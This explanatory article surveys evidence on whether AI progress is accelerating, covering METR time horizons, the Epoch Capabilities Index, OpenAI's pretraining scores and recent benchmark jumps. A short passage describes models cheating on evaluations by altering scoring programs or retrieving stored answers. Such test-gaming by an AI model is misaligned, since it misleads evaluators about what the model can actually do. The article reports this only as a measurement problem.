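# Whether AI progress over the coming decades will be uneven and accelerating

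## What uneven and accelerating progress would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as writing software, answering questions or planning an experiment. Most of its leading systems today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then from practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers release new models every few months, and most score higher than their predecessors on some test. Researchers disagree about how AI will progress over the next five, ten, twenty and fifty years. Progress could be smooth or come in bursts separated by quiet years, and it could continue at its present speed, accelerate or stop.

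"Uneven" and "accelerating" are separate properties. Progress that comes in equal jumps at regular intervals is uneven but doesn't accelerate, while progress that gets slightly faster every month accelerates without any jumps. It also matters what a speaker thinks is progressing, because people who argue about "AI progress" often mean different things by it.

### Capability, adoption and disruption

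Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Researchers track it with benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of problems) and with two summary measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. Adoption is the spread of a technology into use by people and firms, which researchers track through surveys, sales and spending. Disruption is large change in work, output or institutions. Economists look for it in statistics on growth, productivity and employment, together with figures on how widely people use the technology.

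Data from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrate how AI capability, adoption and scientific progress can diverge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes an internal assessment of the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. As evidence of capability, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October 2026, up from 23% in March. As evidence of adoption, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, though this need not reflect an equal gain in ability. The company's activity figures do not show whether science at OpenAI moved faster as a result.

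Benchmarks can also overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks lean towards clear-cut tasks, because a program has to be able to mark the result right or wrong, and that AI does far worse in real research, which is messier. The available numbers are consistent with his argument. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, which means it had an even chance of succeeding at test tasks of that length. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of real assignments a quarter as long. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but benchmark results alone are clearly not enough to predict AI's effect on the economy.

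### How the two main capability measures work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, devised the time horizon. It is based on a finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time a skilled person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. Agents often seem to have the knowledge for each step but fail to string many steps together.

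METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has no reliable attempts and relies on expert estimates.) It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which in symbols is

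probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. A revision by METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more.

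A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so they are closer to how long a new hire would take than someone who knows the code.

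METR's time horizon estimates for individual models have wide error bars. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few harder ones to establish an upper limit. METR itself called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, and in November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended ones. The trend across models is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. He could not rule out that METR's stronger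 testers took the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with a different problem. Any one benchmark is informative for only a while: early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore stitches 41 benchmarks together by using the models that took several of them. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and a later model that took only B can still go on the common scale. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, each model gets a capability score C, and the expected result is

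score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so that a model whose C equals D should get half marks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score, and old scores shift slightly whenever new results come in. The index also inherits the faults of its ingredients, above all that developers can tune a model to do well on known tests. A specialised model may come out low in spite of great skill in its own field.

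### Growth shapes, and why the scale matters

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises over time. An S-curve starts slowly, climbs rapidly and levels off. The table applies each rule to an imaginary time horizon that starts at one hour.

| Shape | Rule | Hours after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
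|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 7 hours a year | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Exponential | Doubles every 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Faster than exponential | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time than the one before | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |
| S-curve | Starts like the exponential, levels off at 100 hours | 7 | 39 | 84 |

After one year, the rows are nearly impossible to tell apart, given error bars like those on Claude Opus 4.6. After three years, the differences are large. In the faster-than-exponential row, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. These times add up to 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic forecast must break down before its final date.

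METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, though it concedes that the first half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential and that tiny differences in early data imply very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling might be.

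Whether a trend is linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Suppose the best available models gain about 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace. That is a straight line on Epoch's chart. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 15 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, which is exponential growth in hours. In the two formulas, the ECI depends on the difference between C and D, and the time horizon depends on the ratio of t to h, so equal steps on one scale tend to become equal multiples on the other. "AI is improving exponentially" can therefore describe a steady trend. The stronger claim, that progress is speeding up, requires more ECI points per year than before or a doubling time that shrinks.

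Even that claim assumes that a unit means the same thing at every point on the scale. Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has equal intervals the way the Celsius scale does, so talk of exponential improvement or of "hitting the wall" lacks a proper vertical axis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated how difficult tasks are for AI based on how long they take humans, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's models went from 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to 40 (o1, December 2024), and most of that gain was in the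 range where difficulty barely rises.

Lewis's objection applies most strongly to claims about how much better a model is. It is weaker when the unit of measurement matters for its own sake, as with the date when an AI can finish a month-long software project, and it does not apply to counts of firms, dollars or jobs.

### Jumps, plateaus and differences between tasks

A jump is an advance well above the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas) calls this a discontinuity and measures it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. In a record of chess programs' ratings, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 equal to slightly more than five years of progress. On a trend of 15 ECI points a year, a model 10 points above the line is 10/15 of a year, or eight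 months, ahead. Ten points also corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon, which take eight months at four months each. A plateau is a stretch in which gains fall short of the trend, and a model 10 points below the line is eight months behind.

Measuring gaps in years of progress avoids arbitrary units, but the result depends on the trend one draws. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter equated gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between Anthropic models with three weeks of progress, using a METR chart whose trend rises 29 points a year. On a trend of 15 points a year, the same gaps would equal nearly six weeks. Jumps of many years are also harder to achieve when the trend is fast. AI Impacts treats jumps of more than ten years as rare in technology generally. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points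 apart.

A jump is easy to confuse with an acceleration. After a pure jump, progress continues at its old rate from a higher level, whereas after an acceleration the rate is higher. Real data may contain both. In the same Anthropic chart, dprkay sees a substantial jump when the company's Mythos family of models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With only a handful of points, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to each.

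Progress can also be uneven across tasks. At a given time, a system may be good at some kinds of work and bad at others that people find no harder, which many writers call jaggedness. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models but 25% of the time at writing software to run them. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warned that the acceleration may not extend to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

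Because AI is better at some tasks than others, steady progress in its abilities can lead to sudden increases in its use. Most jobs combine many tasks, and people have to stay involved as long as AI fails at an essential one. If AI overcomes the last of these weaknesses, its use may spread quickly.

### Four views of what comes next

Four positions recur in the debate, and they partly answer different questions.

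The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something like this soon. Its forecasters all think an AI able to take over AI research will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, according to a November 2026 update quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

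Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has long held that progress will be fast but continuous. He expects that before AI transforms the world within a year, slightly weaker AI will already be changing it very quickly. Continuous progress can still be dangerous. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months.

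The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect society to absorb it over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even if the models improve quickly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect the current method to level off short of human-level intelligence. LeCun thinks AI must learn how the physical world works, and he doubts that training on text can teach it this. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Neither rules out rapid progress after a change of method.

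Several of these views can be true together. Good's argument is about what happens once AI does the research, and Christiano's main claim is about the period before that. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mostly about adoption and disruption, so rapid gains in capability would not by itself refute them. The AI Futures Project disagrees most sharply with LeCun and Marcus, because a machine that takes over AI research in 2027 would almost certainly be a descendant of the models that both critics consider a dead end.

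## Whether measured capabilities are rising faster

Both main capability measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is much less clear whether they are still accelerating or sped up once and have since risen at a steady rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The leading model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 points, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans almost half a year of progress at the faster rate, so a single new model's score is weak evidence about the trend.

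Measured progress seems to have sped up once, in 2024, and kept a fairly steady pace since. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's more recent estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, using its own version of the index. Another year at 14 points would put the best public model near 168 in November 2026. Unreleased models may complicate this picture. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays a METR finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, which public models alone do not clearly show.

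The rate of 8 points a year before 2024 is less certain than the later rate. Epoch calculated it by extending the index back to December 2021, and warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. If the models of 2022 were worse than Epoch estimates, early progress was faster and the acceleration was smaller.

### How to test for a break in a trend

The simplest test is to fit a straight line to all the scores and compare it with a line that can bend at one date, trying every possible date. The second line always fits at least as well because it has more freedom, so a closer fit proves little by itself. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the models available by June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores over the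 next six months. They then repeated the process, adding one model at a time, until they had used all the data.

A single straight line poorly predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for the older kind. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch also filled in daily values between releases and still found the acceleration.

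The acceleration did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted those scores best. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models to work under these limits, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

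The test provides stronger evidence against a constant rate than for any particular pattern of acceleration. Several other accelerating curves predicted each series nearly as well as the two lines did, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A search for a single break will also produce a date even if the change was gradual. A bent line fits best with its break in April 2024, but nothing in particular need have happened that month. Epoch AI has called for methods that look for continuous acceleration directly.

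### METR's time horizon

In Epoch's analysis, METR's series also sped up, but by a smaller amount, 40%, starting in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Estimates of the doubling time since then have been even shorter.

In their original March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. They noted that it might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported that estimate. The January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes the revised data, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

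METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), followed on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 3.6-month figure is second-hand, but it fits the ECI well. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year implies 3.7 months.

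Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in the horizon after five years. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | 8 working years |
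| Models from 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times | 650 working years |
| Update of November 2026, as reported | 3.6 months | 10 times | 100,000 times | 2,100 working years |
| Models from 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times | 1 million times | 21,000 working years |

A task that would take one person eight working years is a project for a small team. One of 650 years would occupy a large organisation, and nobody could time a person doing it. METR would no longer be able to measure the horizon long before it reached such values.

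The start date has so much influence for two reasons. If progress sped up in 2024, a trend line that begins in 2019 averages slow years with fast ones, and a later start removes the slow years. But a later start also leaves fewer models, so each one affects the estimate more. If METR overestimates the newest model's horizon by a factor of two, that adds one false doubling. Six years at the old pace contain about ten true doublings, so an eleventh shortens the estimated doubling time only from 7 months to 6.4. In a one-year window with three true doublings, the same error shortens it from 4 months to 3. The three-month estimate for 2025 alone is therefore the least trustworthy of the four. METR also can't test every model and may skip some releases, which leaves even fewer models in short windows.

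The choice of window does not fully explain the acceleration. By Lee's figures, the horizon of the best models rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. The 12-hour estimate is for Claude Opus 4.6 and has a very wide interval, but even the lower bound of 5 hours gives a doubling time under five months. Fithian's result sharpens the contrast, because the faster growth came at lengths where longer tasks are harder for AI.

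Events during 2026 point the same way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made that January, shortly before the release of Opus 4.6. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours and gave about a one in five chance to anything above 40 hours, which is about a working week. Her forecast is only loosely comparable with later measurements, because METR has since changed its tasks, but a return to the old pace would have left the horizon well short of 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted such a return, with a slowdown beginning in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of it by November.

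The fall in the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of a second acceleration. It is a change of only 10%, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by almost as much just by treating the human times differently.

### What goes wrong at the top of the scale

Arguments that AI progress is accelerating depend most on the newest models, which METR measures least reliably. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 longer software tasks in the revised set, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could hardly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

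The November update deals with this by adding far longer tasks, but that brings back the problem of relying on estimated human times. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so the longest tasks are the most likely to have estimated times. Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally. Newsroom America likewise describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. A wrong estimate for a month-long task can now distort the results, as the lack of such tasks did before.

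An error matters for acceleration only if it changes with task length or over time. METR's average times leave out everyone who tried and gave up, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the failed attempts, the horizons all rose by broadly similar amounts, between 28% and 47%, so the slope of the trend barely changed. But if METR's estimates had been accurate for one-day tasks and double the true length for one-month tasks, the newest models' horizons would be overstated by one doubling, and the curve would seem to bend upwards.

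Cheating can have the same effect. A model may pass a task without doing the work, for example by altering the scoring program or finding a stored answer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and each choice gives a different horizon. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also changes the slope.

The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together but have begun to diverge. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader pointed out that the 80% horizon rose rapidly when reasoning models arrived but then seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, while the 50% horizon did not slow. Other commenters, and by their account some METR staff, suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. Models may also have been reaching longer tasks before they became dependable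 on shorter ones. In that case, anyone who needs reliable work would have seen less acceleration than the 50% horizon suggests.

### The argument from shrinking MMLU gains

Some critics see benchmark scores as evidence that AI progress is slowing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over the same period, according to El Louadi, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concludes that research effort is yielding diminishing returns, and he takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement should take less effort than the last.

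The falling gains cannot support that conclusion. No model can score above 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the models are improving. Under the formula behind the ECI, a model that starts at 50% on a test with a steepness of 1 and gains one unit of capability every year will score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Its yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3, even though its capability rises steadily. If its capability growth instead accelerates, from 1 unit a year to 1.5 and then 2, the scores go from 50% to 73%, 92% and 99%, and the gains still shrink, from 23 points to 19 and then 7.

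When test scores are near the maximum, counting mistakes gives a better idea of progress. Going from 88% to 95% is a gain of only 7 percentage points, but it removes more than half of the errors. This also stops working eventually, because some of the last errors may be faults in the questions or the answer key.

If El Louadi's figures are right, spending rose almost fivefold while the rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled, from 8 points a year to 15, so each dollar bought less progress. Progress can still accelerate despite these diminishing returns, as long as spending grows faster than returns fall. It would slow if spending stopped growing, but one cannot tell from MMLU scores when that will happen.

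El Louadi also presents a chart on which AI progress from 2012 to 2025 follows a smooth line with no turning point. The line shows how much models' prediction error should have fallen given the growth in training compute. He calculated it with a published scaling law, a formula relating compute to prediction error, rather than from test results. Steady growth in compute put through a smooth formula can only produce a smooth line, so the chart would look the same whether or not measured capabilities had accelerated in 2024.

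### From test scores to ordinary work

Advocates of rapid progress sometimes draw conclusions that the same data don't support. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's seven-month doubling trend to 2030 and infers that AI will then be about 200 times more capable than GPT-5. But the trend measures the length of the test tasks AI can complete, and a person who can manage a ten-month project is not obviously 200 times as capable as one who can manage a one-day job. The paper also leaves open whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. The seven-month figure was already out of date for recent models, so the paper's estimate of task length may be too low.

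The trends are also poor evidence about what caused the faster progress. Around the time of the 2024 break, developers began to train models much more heavily by reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with a reward for success), to have them reason step by step, and to use more compute on each answer. These changes all came within a few months, so the date of the break doesn't show which of them was responsible. Whether the faster progress lasts depends on which change caused it and how much further that change can be taken.

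For ordinary work, the best comparison so far comes from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If three and six hours represent the two ranges, METR's formula gives a rough 50% time horizon of a little under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. Agents' time horizons started out far shorter in real research than on METR's tasks, but they did not grow drastically more slowly.

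The same calculation puts the 80% horizon much lower, at about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. Both values are far below the shortest tasks in the data, so they are little more than guesses, but Naam gets a similar result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses ECI scores to estimate that the best model in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. His 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they assigned harder work each month, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest. Even so, both calculations imply that OpenAI could confidently hand over only research tasks that take minutes, after a year in which the headline horizon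 rose from about five hours to a working week.

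## Jumps and plateaus within the trend

A steady rise in the best ECI score can hide a lot of unevenness, because the score combines many tests, several companies and more than one way of improving a model. In November 2026 OpenAI published separate figures for one of those ways. The figures barely changed for almost three years and then improved steeply within a year.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

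Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents and code. In post-training, developers refine it with selected examples and reinforcement learning, which gives it most of its skill at long reasoning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks only pretraining.

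Its measure is log-perplexity. The model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test material is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that OpenAI keeps out of the training data.

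Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Scores improve from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further gain for an unreleased model. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

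The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who relays this, doubts it but thinks it possible. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, and log-perplexity is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, and a model that scored 0.91 would be better than GPT-4. So if OpenAI did not correct for the change, there may have been some progress during the plateau that the scores don't show. The steep gains of 2026 would remain if GPT-5.2 and its successors share a tokenizer.

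According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also concedes that it used little test data. Chance matters less than one might expect, because every model predicts the same code and a lucky or unlucky sample affects them all similarly. A bigger concern is that the sample is all code, so a developer that added more code to its training data would score better on this test without improving equally elsewhere.

Some outside evidence suggests that the plateau was real. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, while Google had made its latest gains through pretraining. That points to a plateau at one company, which a chart of the best model from any company would partly hide.

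The plateau also affected only one part of the process. The ECI rose faster in 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's flat stretch, and OpenAI points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers also object, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low perplexity score doesn't guarantee correct answers.

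The size of the 2026 improvement is hard to judge because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

### Two S-curves that can pass for an exponential

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's exponential trend might consist of two S-curves, one for base models (models fresh from pretraining) and one for reasoning. Their formula is

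h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

where h is the 50% time horizon, and B and R are the quality of the base model and of its reasoning. B and R each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much they contribute. R counts only for models that developers have trained to reason. Because the two parts multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total rising after base models level off.

Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. Without a third breakthrough, growth would then slow.

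The formula implies that the time horizon will never reach four times its June 2026 value. An S-curve at its midpoint has reached half its final height, so better reasoning could at most double the horizon after June 2026. Base models, already past their midpoint, could contribute less than one further doubling. The slowdown should also be visible early, because an S-curve's percentage growth rate has already fallen by half at the midpoint.

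So far there is no sign of this. METR's doubling time had reportedly fallen to 3.6 months by November 2026, when it should have been getting longer. At that pace, the horizon would pass the fourfold limit in January 2027.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a simpler version, a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, which has already failed. GPT-5 came out two months after that midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it would level off below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same week as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the latest models are near 40 hours. METR's change of tasks can't explain a gap that large.

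How they fitted the single curve helps explain the error. They minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. Their method gives a 10% miss on a model with a two-hour horizon 900 times the weight of a 10% miss on one with a four-minute horizon, so the early years of exponential growth hardly affect the curve.

The idea of separate components has held up better than the dates. OpenAI's base models did stall while reasoning drove further progress, much as the formula assumes. But pretraining improved again in 2026, when the base curve should have been nearly flat. Ge and colleagues had said that continued exponential growth would need a new breakthrough, and they could count this as one. However, a theory that can add another S-curve whenever progress continues cannot predict when a plateau will come. They presented theirs as a plausible alternative to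 METR's trend, not as a rigorous forecast.

### How large the recent steps were

The most striking recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in early September, on the same harness (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which had context-management features designed by OpenAI, so the software alone made a difference of 37 points.

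Some steps look larger in percentage points than they are, and others look smaller. In the formula behind the ECI, a steady gain in capability produces a steady gain in log-odds, ln(score / (100% − score)). The table shows four steps in log-odds. The figures for ARC-AGI-2, an older test of abstract puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

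| Test and period | Score before | Score after | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, March to July 2026 | 0.5% | 30.2% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3, July to September 2026 | 30.2% | 62.7% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (four weeks) | 17.6% | 52.9% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (four weeks) | 76.3% | 80.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On this scale, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly but at a nearly constant pace. The conversion is rough because a score of 0.5% reflects very few successes. The test is also too new to have an earlier trend for comparison, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise equals.

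The last two rows compare the same two models over the same four weeks. GPT-5.2 improved far more on abstract puzzles than on programming, even when measured in log-odds. OpenAI's pretraining scores were flat at the time, so post-training can evidently produce large jumps on particular tests.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest recent jump on a broad measure. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks, and its chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. The company's earlier trend of 15.7 points a year would have added less than 3 points in that time. The additional 5 or so points put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of that trend.

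Anthropic also fitted bent lines to its scores. A line that bends at Opus 4.6 gives a later rate of 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old rate, but moving the bend one model earlier, to Opus 4.5, reduces this to 28.8 points, less than twice the old rate. The steeper line implies a gain of about 11 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which would put Mythos Preview six or seven months ahead of the old trend. That lead is far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts treats as rare. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI.

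Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, so the jump did not immediately extend to all of the company's models. The faster pace that dprkay found afterwards was within the Mythos family.

Most steps from one model to the next are smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and by 9 points on a test of scientific work. It did both at less than a third of the cost, which the scores don't measure.

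### Sudden abilities and the effect of scoring

Researchers noticed abrupt improvements well before these models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. One example was three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at it, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

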